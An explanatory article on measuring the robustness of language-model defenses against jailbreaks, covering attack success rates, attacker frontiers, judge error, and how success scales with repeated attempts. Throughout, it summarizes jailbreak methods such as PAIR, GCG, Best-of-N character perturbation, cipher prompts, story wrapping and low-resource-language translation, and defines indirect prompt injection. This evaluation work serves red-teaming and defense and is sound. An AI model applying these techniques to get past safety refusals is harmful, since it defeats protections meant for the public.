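# Measuring AI robustness by what attackers must trade: success, cost, queries and detection

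## What are an attack success rate and an attacker frontier?

Adversarial robustness is the ability of an AI system to keep behaving as its developer intends when someone tries to make it do otherwise. An *attack* is an input, or a procedure for producing inputs, meant to make the system misbehave. A *defense* is anything the developer uses to make attacks harder, such as training the model to refuse certain requests, screening inputs and outputs with a second model, capping queries per account, or having staff look for suspicious accounts and close them. Developers, outside researchers and government institutes test defenses by attacking them, a practice called red teaming. They usually summarize the result as one percentage, the *attack success rate* (ASR).

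An attack success rate leaves out the resources an attacker needed. Suppose an attack works on 40% of harmful requests. An amateur might be able to do this with one query, or it might take an expert a month and ten thousand queries, half of which set off an alarm. The difference matters a good deal to the developer. Some researchers therefore report success together with the money, computation or queries used. The fullest version of this approach describes a defense by its *attacker frontier*, the whole set of trade-offs it leaves open to an attacker.

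### Attacks, access and threat models

A *jailbreak* gets a language model to give help that its developer wants it to refuse, such as a guide to building a phishing website. A *universal jailbreak* works across many harmful requests, so an attacker who finds one can reuse it without searching again. In a *prompt injection*, the attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or other document, and a model that reads the document while working for somebody else carries them out. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, calls this indirect prompt injection and traces it to the fact that language models receive instructions and data through the same channel.

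The two attacks require different resources. A jailbreaker only needs to be able to send queries, and can see every reply and try again. Someone injecting instructions needs to control material that the model will read, and may never learn what the model did with it.

Attackers also differ in how much of the system they can see. *White-box* access means full knowledge of the system, including the model's internal weights. *Black-box* access means sending inputs and seeing outputs, with little or no knowledge of how the system works inside. *Gray-box* access is anything in between. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) treats white-box tests as the most accurate measure of a defense, because white-box access allows the strongest attacks. The boundary between these categories is not strict, because attacks computed on a model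 with published weights can also work on closed models, as Vassilev and colleagues point out.

A *threat model* is a written statement of such assumptions. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) say in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that it should cover the adversary's goals, knowledge and capabilities. They were writing mainly about image classifiers, but the definition applies to other AI systems too. They insist on a threat model because without one, the claim that a defense works is either impossible to refute or too easy to refute. They also adopt Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from nineteenth-century cryptography, which is to assume that the attacker knows how the defense works and to keep secret only something small and replaceable, such as a key. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs* lists computational effort alongside knowledge and constraints when it defines what an attacker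 can do. A threat model can fix how much computational effort the attacker can use, and a frontier shows what happens as that amount varies.

### The attack success rate

To compute an ASR, a tester draws up a list of goals (for jailbreaks, a list of harmful requests), runs an attack on each and passes the model's responses to a *judge*. The judge may be a person, a rule that looks for certain phrases, or another language model, and it decides whether the attack succeeded. Then:

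ASR = goals the judge marks as reached ÷ goals tried

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) observe in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that the name "attack success rate" is a little misleading, because the fraction usually counts goals, not attacks. If a tester sends the same request 50 times and the model complies once, the success rate per attempt is 2%, but a count of goals records a full success because the attacker reached this goal. The notation *ASR@k* removes the ambiguity because it means the share of goals that the attacker reaches at least once within k attempts.

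Even "one attempt" is ambiguous. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) runs each attack once per forbidden request, but a single run of an iterative attack can include several queries. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026), which tests AI agents over long conversations, separately caps the number of strategies the attacker may try and the number of turns per strategy. It criticizes the usual success rate for ignoring the cost of the attack.

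The rate also has no meaning without its threat model. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robots and other embodied systems, gives the examples of a backdoor planted during training and a visual patch that makes a robot do its task worse. The success rates of these two attacks measure different risks.

### The attacker frontier

Fix a defense D and a threat model. Every known attack on D then yields four numbers, (s, c, q, r):

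- s, the share of goals the attack reaches;
- c, its cost to the attacker in money or computation;
- q, the number of *target calls*, meaning queries to the defended model;
- r, the probability that the defender detects the attacker.

The cost c includes *attacker calls*, which are queries to a helper model that writes or revises the attacks.

Attackers want s to be high and the other three to be low, so attack 1 *dominates* attack 2 if s₁ ≥ s₂, c₁ ≤ c₂, q₁ ≤ q₂ and r₁ ≤ r₂, with at least one of the four inequalities strict. The attacker frontier of D, a Pareto front, is the set of tuples that no other known attack's tuple dominates. An attacker who cares only about these four measures has no reason to use an attack that isn't on the frontier.

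Dominance occurs in practice. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) includes PAIR and TAP, which refine a prompt over several rounds, and PAP, which has no refinement rounds. Against Fable 5.1, the newest model in the study, PAP was both the cheapest and the most effective attack. It dominated every other attack tested on those two measures, so the tested frontier is a single point. An attacker with a larger budget would have gained nothing by switching to one of the other methods.

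More often the frontier is a curve, and a single technique can supply many of its points. A technique stopped after 10 queries and the same technique stopped after 100 count as separate attacks, each with its own tuple. TAP's results against Fable 5.1 show the shape such a curve may take. Of its 670 successes, 364 came at the first step, and the number of new successes had dropped sharply by the third.

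The definition includes only known attacks, so a measured frontier is a lower bound on what attackers can do. If the defense stays the same, new discoveries can only move the frontier in the attacker's favor. Carlini and colleagues call robustness a negative goal because a defender has to show that no attack works, while testers can only report on the attacks they tried.

### Points and slices

An attack success rate (ASR) gives only s, the success coordinate, for one attack. The attack also has a cost, a number of queries and a chance of being detected, but the ASR doesn't include them. The attack is a point on the frontier, or behind it if another attack succeeds as often and does better on the other three coordinates. ASR@k measures how success changes with the number of attempts, which gives a slice through the frontier with success on one axis and attempts on the other. It doesn't measure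 money or detection.

Several recent proposals measure the frontier in other ways. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) plots the share of attacks that succeed against the average computation they use, counted in arithmetic operations, as the query budget grows. It then uses the curve to find the computation at which success reaches 50%. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates how many dollars an attacker must spend to find a reusable universal jailbreak for a given model and type of harm. *Fair ASR* (2026) compares how well different jailbreak methods do when each is allowed the same number of calls to the target model.

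Each of these measures describes a slice by either fixing the attacker's budget and giving the success possible within it, or fixing a level of success and giving the budget needed to reach it. Research on image classifiers used both approaches. The budget was the size of the change an attacker could make to a picture, written as ε. Carlini and colleagues give two definitions of robustness: the worst error an attacker can cause with a change smaller than ε, and the average size of the smallest change that causes an error.

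Success and effort can also be combined into one number. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* scores a failed attack 0 and a successful attack 1 minus a penalty that grows with the square of the number of extra steps. The penalty never exceeds 0.2 in its experiments. An attack that always succeeds, but only at the last permitted step, therefore averages 0.8, the same as an attack that succeeds 80% of the time with no extra steps. A developer would want to distinguish these two attacks but can't do so from the combined score alone.

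### When one defense beats another

One defense is better than another everywhere if the attacker's highest achievable success rate is lower at every combination of cost, queries and detection risk the attacker might accept. This case is easy to judge, and any sensible summary number would rank the first defense higher.

Other defenses move only part of the frontier. A limit of 50 queries per account doesn't stop an attack that works on the third query, but it may stop one that needs 5,000. A filter that recognizes published jailbreaks has roughly the opposite effect, stopping people who copy a prompt from a website but not experts who write new ones.

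Two defenses are hard to rank when their curves cross. Suppose that under defense A, each attempt at any goal succeeds with probability 2%, independently of earlier attempts. This could be a model that nearly always refuses but answers a little differently each time. Under defense B, attacks on 10% of goals succeed at the first attempt and attacks on the rest never do, as with a filter that works perfectly on the topics it covers but leaves a tenth of the goals uncovered. The chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − 0.98^k for A, and 10% for B whatever k is.

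| Attempts per goal (k) | ASR@k under A | ASR@k under B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 10% |
| 5 | 9.6% | 10% |
| 6 | 11.4% | 10% |
| 35 | 50.7% | 10% |
| 100 | 86.7% | 10% |

A tester who makes one attempt per goal will report that A is five times as good as B. From the sixth attempt on, B does better, and after 100 attempts per goal an attacker has reached about 87% of the goals under A but still only 10% under B. The same slice also shows how many attempts an attacker needs to reach a given share of the goals. Half the goals can be reached within 35 attempts each under A, but no number of attempts is enough under B. Real goals vary in difficulty, so real curves lie somewhere between these two shapes.

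The table also rests on the assumption that the attacker makes the same number of attempts at every goal. In practice, which defense is harder to beat depends on what the attacker wants. Someone after one particular piece of help will keep trying, and will find B harder unless that goal is in the unprotected tenth. Someone who would accept any harmful output can try each goal once and move on. That attacker succeeds about once every 10 queries under B and once every 50 under A, so A is harder until the untried goals run out.

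The example also shows why a frontier needs a clear definition of cost. *Quantitative analysis of attack-fault trees via Markov decision processes* (2024), which computes fronts of success probability against cost, defines both a maximal and an expected cost for each attack strategy. Suppose an attacker makes up to 100 attempts per goal and stops at the first success. The maximum is 100 attempts per goal under both defenses, but the average is about 43 under A and about 90 under B, where most attempts go to goals the attacker never achieves. If each attempt carries some risk of detection, B also gives the defender about twice as many chances to detect the attacker.

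### Fronts in older security work

Security researchers used fronts of this kind on other systems before testers applied them to language models. An *attack tree* is a diagram with the attacker's goal at the top and basic steps at the bottom. Gates between them show whether a goal needs all the steps beneath it or only one. In *Cost-damage analysis of attack trees*, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga (2023) compute the front between an attack's cost and the damage it does. They also construct trees in which no attack dominates any other, so every combination of steps stays on the front. A complete front can be too long to print, which is a practical reason to publish slices.

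*Attack-defense trees* add the defender's countermeasures and what they cost. *Attack-Defense Trees with Offensive and Defensive Attributes (with Appendix)* (Copae, Soltani and Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, 2025) finds the cheapest attack that still works at each level of defensive spending, and keeps the combinations that are best for the defender. One example is the theft of money through a cash machine or online banking, with costs in arbitrary units. The cheapest theft costs the attacker 80 if the defender spends nothing, 90 if the defender spends 20, and 140 if the defender spends 50. An earlier analysis of the same tree produced only the figure 140, because it counted only attacks that no countermeasure could prevent, as though the defender had unlimited money. For a bank with 20 units to spend, that figure is 50 too high.

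For an attack tree, an analyst lists every step in advance and assigns each one a cost. In the money-theft case, a step works whenever the attacker pays for it and no countermeasure blocks it, so the resulting front is exact for the tree as drawn. Someone testing a language model, however, has to estimate success from a sample of attempts, without a complete list of the prompts an attacker might write.

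## When can two attack success rates be compared?

Suppose one jailbreak method succeeds on 65% of harmful requests and another on 40%, against the same model. Chouldechova and colleagues compare this with a medical trial in which 65% of patients on a new treatment and 40% on the standard one are alive after three years. A doctor who calls the new treatment better is making a claim about future patients, who weren't in the trial, and assuming that three-year survival is the right measure, though side effects and price may matter too. A researcher who calls the first jailbreak better is likewise generalizing beyond the test and assuming that success rate is the right measure.

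A medical trial would be useless if it compared two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under an old one. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that jailbreak researchers often make comparisons of this kind. They give two conditions that together are enough for a meaningful comparison: the two rates estimate quantities that it makes sense to compare (*conceptual coherence*), and each rate estimates its quantity accurately (*measurement validity*). Larger samples reduce chance error and confidence intervals quantify it, but neither corrects a measurement that is wrong in the same direction every time.

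Chouldechova and colleagues define what an attack success rate estimates by adding probabilities to the threat model. Their threat model has three parts: an exact criterion for a successful attack, a distribution of goals that attackers might have, and the conditions under which the attacker works. The true success probability, α, is the chance that an attack under those conditions meets the criterion on a goal drawn from that distribution. Testers can't observe α directly, so they use a judge in place of the criterion and a list of requests in place of the distribution. Either substitution can introduce error. The criterion also has to be sensible. A rule that any reply containing the word "hibiscus" is unsafe would be exact but wouldn't measure safety.

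### Attempts and settings

A comparison of two attacks on Llama 2 13B Chat, an open model, fails the coherence test. Generation Exploitation, which leaves the request unchanged and samples many replies under different randomness settings, scored 89%. GCG, which searches for a string of characters to add to the request, scored 31%. Generation Exploitation had 392 replies per request to choose from and GCG had one, so the first figure is close to an ASR@392 and the second is an ASR@1. An attack with a 1% chance of success on each try has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 independent tries. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer test would count GCG as successful if any of 392 strings it tried during its search worked.

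They also tested repetition without any jailbreak, sending 160 plain requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each at a high randomness setting. The model complied at least once with 83% of the requests. An earlier evaluation of 17 jailbreak methods, with about 50 tries each, had reported 88% for the best method on this model and less than 60% for most of the others. The two studies used different judges, so the figures are only roughly comparable.

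Changing the number and arrangement of attempts can reverse the ranking of two attacks. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested eight attacks on three small open models, using the same 50 harmful requests for each. One attack, rewriting, has the target model rephrase a request repeatedly. Another, DeepInception, wraps the request in a science-fiction story. On Vicuna-7B, rewriting scored 64% with five separate searches of up to five rounds each, and DeepInception scored 32% with a single reply. When each attack was allowed at most five replies, rewriting had only one search and fell to 16%, while DeepInception rose to 66%. Rewriting lost four of its five starting points as well as most of its replies, so the reply limit may not explain the whole reversal. Each experiment was also run only once, and the paper doesn't claim that the differences are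 statistically significant.

Most attacks have settings, and researchers often report only the setting that worked best. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, propose two additional measures. *Union Coverage* is the share of goals that at least one tested setting reaches. The *Variant Sensitivity Measure* (VSM) shows how unusual the best setting is:

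VSM = (best ASR − mean ASR) ÷ best ASR

This measure of how much an attack's success depends on its settings is 0 if all settings do equally well and approaches 1 if only one of many works. Two attacks, PAIR and bijection learning, were tested on 100 requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. PAIR was run with 9 settings, which varied the instructions to its helper model and the number of rounds. Bijection learning, which teaches the target model a cipher and then sends the request in that cipher, was run with 36 settings.

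| Attack and target | Mean ASR | Best ASR | Union Coverage | VSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR, Mistral-7B | 39.7% | 69% | 88% | 0.43 |
| PAIR, Qwen3-0.6B | 51.6% | 75% | 93% | 0.31 |
| Bijection, Qwen3-0.6B | 7.1% | 52% | 85% | 0.86 |
| Bijection, Mistral-7B | 15.9% | 81% | 100% | 0.80 |
| Bijection, Llama-3.1-8B | 2.7% | 17% | 43% | 0.84 |

Union Coverage exceeds the best single setting's score by 18 to 33 percentage points. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal argue that the best setting's score isn't the only one that matters, because attackers can try several settings and different settings work on different requests.

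Part of the gap, though, comes from extra attempts, because trying all 36 cipher settings takes 36 queries per goal and using the best single setting takes one. On Mistral-7B, the setting that scored 81% leaves all 26 letters unchanged, so the cipher encodes nothing. Six of the 36 settings have this property and differ only in how many worked examples come before the request. Together, those six succeed on 95% of the goals, so most of the rise from 81% to 100% came from repeating nearly the same unencoded request. A fairer baseline would run the best setting 36 times per goal.

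VSM is weak in a different way, since it depends on which settings the researcher includes. Adding ten settings that never work lowers the mean and raises VSM, but makes no difference to an attacker who already knows the best setting.

### Errors by the judge

Even with matched attempts and settings, the judge can make two equal systems look different. A judge's *true positive rate* (TPR) is the share of real successes that it marks as successes. Its *false positive rate* (FPR) is the share of failures that it wrongly marks as successes. For one attempt per goal, the average measured rate is:

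expected ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues apply this to two systems that both have a true success probability of 0.50. The judge's TPR and FPR are 0.76 and 0.16 on the first system's replies, and 0.90 and 0.30 on the second's:

- First system: 0.76 × 0.50 + 0.16 × 0.50 = 0.46
- Second system: 0.90 × 0.50 + 0.30 × 0.50 = 0.60

The second system looks 14 points less safe, although the two are equally safe. The judge labels 80% of each system's replies correctly, so checking its overall accuracy wouldn't reveal the problem.

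An inaccurate judge can still rank two systems correctly on single attempts if its error rates are the same on both. In that case, the formula implies that the measured difference equals the true difference multiplied by (TPR − FPR). With a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.30, a true difference of 10 points would appear as 6.

There is good evidence that judges don't meet this condition. Nguyen and colleagues scored their eight attacks in three ways. Keyword matching counts any reply without a listed refusal phrase as a success. A fine-tuned classifier gives each reply a risk score. A language model, Qwen3-30B, checks whether a reply refuses and how specific and convincing it is, using a rubric from *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024), which attributed exaggerated claims of near-100% success to poor sets of requests and poor scoring.

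One of the eight attacks translates requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. Across 150 combinations of request and model, its success rate was 96.0% as judged by keyword matching, 62.7% by the classifier and 2.7% by Qwen3-30B. It ranked first under the first two judges and last under the third. Of the 50 Vicuna-7B replies that the researchers reviewed, 31 only translated the request back into English. Such replies contain no refusal but don't help anyone commit a crime, which may explain why the success rates differ so much.

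We can't assume the third judge is correct, because Nguyen and colleagues didn't check it against human labels. The attack it ranked highest, PAP at 52.7%, also uses the same model, Qwen3-30B, to write its prompts. Qwen3-30B isn't always the strictest of the three judges either. For DeepInception, it labeled 56 out of 150 as successes, while the classifier labeled none.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) provides the human labels that Nguyen and colleagues lacked. It compares the verdicts of four automated judges with human ratings of 6,642 replies that five attacks drew from four open models. On a set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, the judges did only slightly better than chance on average. A majority vote among the judges wouldn't solve this, because on some requests they agreed almost unanimously on the wrong verdict.

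Judges perform better in everyday use than these figures suggest, because people labeled only replies that another automated judge had marked as harmful. This excluded the plain refusals that any judge can recognize. But replies marked as harmful are the ones an ASR counts as successes. In one comparison, an attack called Best-of-N, which resends a request many times with small random changes to its characters, had the highest measured success rate. It had the lowest after the researchers multiplied each attack's rate by the share of its apparent successes that people had confirmed.

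A tester who knows the judge's error rates can correct for them. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a formula from medical screening which, in the notation used here, is:

corrected ASR = (measured ASR − FPR) ÷ (TPR − FPR)

It gives 0.50 for both systems in the example above. The tester has to estimate the two error rates from human-labeled replies, which adds uncertainty. In one of their cases, with a TPR of 0.9, an FPR of 0.3 and a measured rate of 30%, getting a confidence interval narrower than 10 points takes about 200 labeled replies, no matter how many replies the judge scores.

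The correction can also make an estimate less accurate if the judge's error rates were measured on a different system's replies. Correcting the second system's 0.60 with the first system's error rates gives 0.73, which is further from the true rate than the uncorrected figure. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore recommend that testers report the judge's performance separately for each target system and each jailbreak method.

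In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) tested eight open models and found unsafe replies to 11.08% of plain requests and 18.65% of requests under attack. Against human labels, their judge missed 16.4% of unsafe replies and wrongly flagged 37.9% of safe ones. These error rates can't hold for the benchmark's own replies, because a judge with such rates would flag at least 37.9% of any large set. Applying the correction formula to the rate under attack gives −42%. This is possibly because the labeled replies came from only 15 requests, while the benchmark uses 264. The benchmark grades each model relative to a reference model, which is meant to correct for errors common to all models, but Maple, Yucel and colleagues acknowledge that errors that vary between models may remain.

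### The choice of harmful requests

The list of requests can be as misleading as the judge. The 160 requests in the evaluation of 17 jailbreak methods were supposed to break AI companies' usage policies, but one of them asks for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues examined the ten requests about political activities and found one whose answer would clearly violate OpenAI's policy, seven that were borderline and two that were clearly harmless. The evaluation had presented success rates of over 80% in this category against GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as evidence that the policy was failing. Chouldechova and colleagues used the same 160 requests when they reached an 83% success rate by plain repetition, so some of those successes may be harmless answers too.

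Attack success rates also depend on whether the requests have a legitimate use. *ClearHarm* (Hollinsworth, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025) discusses a StrongREJECT request for a bot that posts hate speech automatically. If an attacker removes the word "hate", the model can help build an ordinary posting bot, which is most of what the attacker needs. Attacks that rephrase requests heavily, such as PAP, look very effective on requests like this. *ClearHarm* instead contains unambiguously harmful requests, for example about building chemical or biological weapons, and attacks get harmful replies to them less easily. A low success rate on such requests is informative about weapons but is much weaker evidence about fraud or harassment.

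Comparisons between types of harm are also weak unless the requests are equally difficult. A model may appear more vulnerable on hate speech than on weapons only because the hate speech requests were easier. Chouldechova and colleagues say that such comparisons make sense if the requests represent what users send, since the rates then describe how often each kind of harm occurs in practice. Few lists of requests are sampled that way. The MLCommons benchmark team kept requests that at least two of twelve models had answered unsafely, favored those that most models had handled safely, and had reviewers pick the ones easiest to turn into jailbreaks. This is a reasonable way to find requests on which attacks can make a difference, but the resulting 18.65% doesn't estimate how often attacks succeed in general.

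### What a frontier can and can't repair

Reporting a frontier fixes the mismatch between one attempt and 392, because it shows each attack's success at the same number of attempts. A single ASR also avoids the mismatch if testers agree on the number of attempts and state it.

 

Judge error affects every point on a frontier, and its effect grows with the number of attempts. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a judge which wrongly marks 1% of failed attempts as successes, independently each time, will report success on about 39.5% of goals after 50 attempts each, even if no attack ever works.

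False positives would severely distort the earlier comparison of two defenses. Under defense B, attacks reach 10% of goals at the first attempt and no more after that. With a 1% false positive rate, B's measured success would be 10.9% after one attempt, which is almost right, but 67% after 100. Defense A's measured success after 100 attempts would be 95% instead of the true 87%, so the difference between the defenses would shrink from 77 points to 28. A tester would also report that an attacker can reach half the goals under B within 59 attempts, when no number of attempts is enough. To reduce this error, *A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several apparent successes for each goal before counting it as reached. Testers can also have people check the replies that decide whether a goal counts.

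Harmless requests distort the curve mainly at its start. If a fifth of the goals were harmless requests that the model answers on the first attempt, the first-attempt success rates would be 22% under A and 28% under B, instead of 2% and 10%. B would look slightly worse than A, although its first-attempt success rate on harmful requests is five times as high. The number of attempts needed to reach half the goals under A would fall from 35 to 24, with no change in how well the defense resists harmful requests.

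## How does success grow with repeated attempts?

An attacker who fails can usually try again, so the success rate for one attempt is only the start of the curve. The simplest model of the rest assumes that every attempt at a goal succeeds with the same probability p, whatever happened on earlier attempts. All k attempts then fail with probability (1 − p)^k, which gives:

ASR@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

This is the formula behind defense A in the earlier example, and it grows quickly. (Not every paper uses the notation this way. In Rodríguez Béjar, Braghin and colleagues (2026), in *ContextualJailbreak*, "ASR@4" is the share of goals that draw a reply with a harm score of at least 4 out of 5, and has nothing to do with four attempts.)

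Measured curves rise more slowly, because goals differ in difficulty. The easy goals fall in the first few attempts, and the ones left over are harder than average. If goal i has its own probability pᵢ, the formula becomes an average:

ASR@k = average over all goals of 1 − (1 − pᵢ)^k

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Depth, Not Breadth*, tested two defenses on the open model Gemma-2-9B, making 100 attempts at each of 100 harmful requests. One defense, a separate classifier that screens requests, let 4.4% of single attempts succeed. The other, SAGE, which has the model itself check each request before answering, let 0.2% succeed. Yet after 100 attempts at each request, the attacker had succeeded on 10 of the requests under the classifier and 12 under SAGE.

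If every goal had the average probability, the totals would have been about 99 and 18. The classifier's failures were all on ten requests, where nearly half of the attempts worked, so it behaved much like defense B. SAGE's few failures were spread thinly over twelve requests, so it was closer to defense A. Judged by single-attempt rates alone, SAGE would have looked 22 times as good as the classifier.

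Within the number of attempts actually made, a tester can compute ASR@k without any theory. Suppose a tester stores m attempts at a goal and h of them succeeded. The chance that a random k of the m include at least one success is:

1 − C(m − h, k) ÷ C(m, k)

Here C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from m. A goal with 2 successes in 100 attempts has an estimated ASR@10 of 19%. Averaging these estimates over all goals gives the curve up to k = m. For larger k, the tester has to extrapolate.

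### Best-of-N and the power law

Most efforts to extrapolate build on *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the attack that resends a request with random changes to its characters. The researchers tried each of 159 HarmBench requests up to 10,000 times, and people reviewed every reply that the automated judge marked as harmful. The attack succeeded on 89% of the requests with GPT-4o and 78% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These results are for 2024 models and matter here for how success grows with the number of attempts.

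On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, success was 41% after 100 attempts. Had all requests been equally difficult, it would have passed 99% by 1,000 attempts, but even 10,000 attempts brought it only to 78%. Hughes and colleagues found that a power law fitted most of their curves well:

−log(ASR@N) ≈ a × N^(−b)

N is the number of attempts (k in the formulas above), and a and b are constants fitted to each model. When success is close to 100%, −log(ASR@N) is almost equal to the share of goals still unbroken, so under a power law each tenfold increase in attempts shrinks that share by the same factor. Hughes and colleagues used the law and the first 1,000 attempts to forecast success at the end of each run. Their forecasts were off by 4.6 percentage points on average, and were consistently too low for models on which the attack eventually did best.

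The power law was puzzling because repeated attempts at any single goal should make the chance of failure fall exponentially, much faster than a power law. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, confirmed on the Best-of-N data that single goals follow the exponential curve. They proved that the average over goals can still follow a power law, depending on how many goals have success probabilities very close to zero. Under mild conditions, the average follows a power law with exponent b exactly when the density of goals with probability p behaves like p^(b − 1) as p approaches zero. When the number of attempts N is large, attacks have already succeeded on the easy goals, so the curve depends on the few goals where they almost never succeed.

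This also explained why Llama 3 8B was an exception, with success growing faster than any power law. The attack broke every request on that model within the permitted attempts, so no group of extremely hard requests slowed the growth.

### From a hundred attempts to a thousand

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, turn this idea into a forecasting method called SABER. They assume that the success probability θ varies between goals according to a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves on the interval from 0 to 1 with two parameters, α and β. Its density is:

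θ^(α − 1) × (1 − θ)^(β − 1) ÷ B(α, β)

B(α, β) is the constant that makes the total probability 1. It equals Γ(α)Γ(β) ÷ Γ(α + β), where Γ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial to numbers that aren't whole. When α is small, many goals have a success probability near zero.

A goal with probability θ survives N attempts with probability (1 − θ)^N. Averaging this over the distribution gives the share of goals still unbroken:

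1 − ASR@N = ∫₀¹ (1 − θ)^N × θ^(α − 1) × (1 − θ)^(β − 1) ÷ B(α, β) dθ

The two powers of (1 − θ) combine into (1 − θ)^(β + N − 1). What remains under the integral is another Beta density without its constant, with β + N in place of β, so the integral can be written down at once:

1 − ASR@N = B(α, β + N) ÷ B(α, β) = [Γ(α + β) ÷ Γ(β)] × [Γ(β + N) ÷ Γ(α + β + N)]

For large N the second bracket is close to N^(−α), which leaves the SABER law:

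ASR@N ≈ 1 − [Γ(α + β) ÷ Γ(β)] × N^(−α)

The exponent α corresponds to b in the Best-of-N power law. This agrees with the theorem of Schaeffer and colleagues, because the Beta density is roughly proportional to θ^(α − 1) near zero.

Feng and colleagues use α = 0.4 and β = 4 in a simulation. With these values, the average success probability is α ÷ (α + β), or 9.1%, and the constant Γ(4.4) ÷ Γ(4) is about 1.69.

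| Attempts per goal | Every goal at 9.1% | Beta distribution, exact | SABER law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 9.1% | not valid |
| 10 | 61.4% | 40.7% | 32.7% |
| 100 | 99.99% | 73.6% | 73.2% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 89.4% | 89.3% |

The law approximates the exact value poorly for a handful of attempts but very closely from 100 attempts on. After 100 attempts, an attacker would still have failed to reach more than a quarter of the goals. A tester who knew only the 9.1% success rate and assumed that all goals were equally difficult would expect the attacker to have reached practically all of them by then.

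With an exponent of α, halving the share of unbroken goals takes 2^(1/α) times as many attempts, which is about 5.7 times for α = 0.4 and 76 times for α = 0.16. Success therefore grows slowly when α is small. Feng and colleagues say at one point that a small α makes risk grow rapidly, but this contradicts their own formula.

To use the law, a tester makes n attempts at each goal, counts the successes and finds the α and β that make those counts most probable. The version that worked best in most cases needs only α. Dividing the law at N by the law at n cancels the constant and leaves the *anchored estimator*:

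ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n) × (n ÷ N)^α

The measured success rate at 100 attempts is 73%, which leaves 27% unbroken. With α = 0.4, the forecast unbroken share at 1,000 attempts is 27% × 0.1^0.4, or 10.7%, so the forecast success rate is 89.3%.

Feng and colleagues tested this on twelve combinations of three attacks, two target models (GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-8B) and two judges, using the same 159 HarmBench requests as Hughes and colleagues. They made 10,000 attempts per request to establish the true curves, then forecast ASR@1000 from samples of 100. The twelve errors in the results table average 1.66 percentage points, which matches the paper's abstract but not its introduction, which gives 1.25. The largest error was 6.05 points, where the forecast was 82.5% and the true figure was 88.6%.

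The comparison method did much worse, with an average error of 12.04 points. It takes the success rate observed for each goal in 100 attempts and uses it as p in 1 − (1 − p)^N. It therefore predicts that any goal with no successes in those attempts will never be achieved. But a goal with a true success probability of 0.5% per attempt has about a 61% chance of no successes in 100 attempts and less than a 1% chance of none in 1,000.

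When success is already near 100%, an error of one or two points in the predicted success rate can be a large error in the share of requests left unbroken. SABER predicted that Best-of-N's character changes would succeed on 96.4% of requests against Llama-3.1-8B, with HarmBench's own classifier as the judge, and the true rate was 97.55%. The predicted share of unbroken requests was therefore 3.6%, almost one and a half times the true 2.45%.

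Solving the same equation for the number of attempts gives an estimate of how many an attacker needs to reach a given level of success. In three cases, forecasts based on 200 attempts estimated that 95% success would take 466, 382 and 197 attempts; the true numbers were 484, 320 and 223.

If two attacks differ in α, their ranking can reverse as the number of attempts grows. Feng and colleagues attacked GPT-4.1-mini with random character changes and with ADV-LLM, a model trained to write text that is added to a harmful request. Their fitted parameters imply single-attempt success of about 15% for the character changes and 27% for ADV-LLM. The character changes were ahead by 15 attempts, and after 1,000 they had succeeded on 93% of the requests, compared with 75% for ADV-LLM. ADV-LLM succeeded sooner on easy requests but made little progress on hard ones, and its α was 0.16, compared with 0.37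 for the character changes.

### Why average effort misleads

The same spread in difficulty makes the average number of attempts a poor summary of the work an attacker faces. Xiu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack*, ran one attack on 40 open models, with 100 harmful requests per model and no limit on the number of rounds. It eventually succeeded on every request. The number of rounds before the first success varied enormously:

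| Model | Mean rounds | Median rounds | Most rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 4.46 | 1 | 316 |
| MiMo-7B-RL | 16.90 | 2 | 926 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 17.36 | 14 | 87 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 64.96 | 31 | 402 |

Measured by the mean number of rounds per request, MiMo-7B-RL and Qwen2.5-14B are about equally hard to break. But at least half of the requests on MiMo-7B-RL took no more than two rounds, while a typical request on Qwen2.5-14B took 14. One request accounts for 926 of the roughly 1,690 rounds spent on MiMo-7B-RL, and without it the mean would be 7.7. On Mistral-7B-v0.3, a single request took 71% of all the rounds.

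On 30 of the 40 models, at least one request took more than 30 rounds to break, so a tester who stopped at 30 would have wrongly recorded some requests as safe.

The problem is more extreme in the SABER model, where the expected number of attempts before the first success is infinite if α is 1 or less, because goals with tiny success probabilities contribute so much to the average. Ten of the twelve fits by Feng and colleagues had an α below 1. A tester always gets a finite mean because testing has to stop, but that mean depends on when it stops. With α = 0.4 and β = 4, the mean number of attempts per goal is about 40 if the tester gives up after 100 attempts, 172 after 1,000 and 702 after 10,000. The median is 18 in all three cases.

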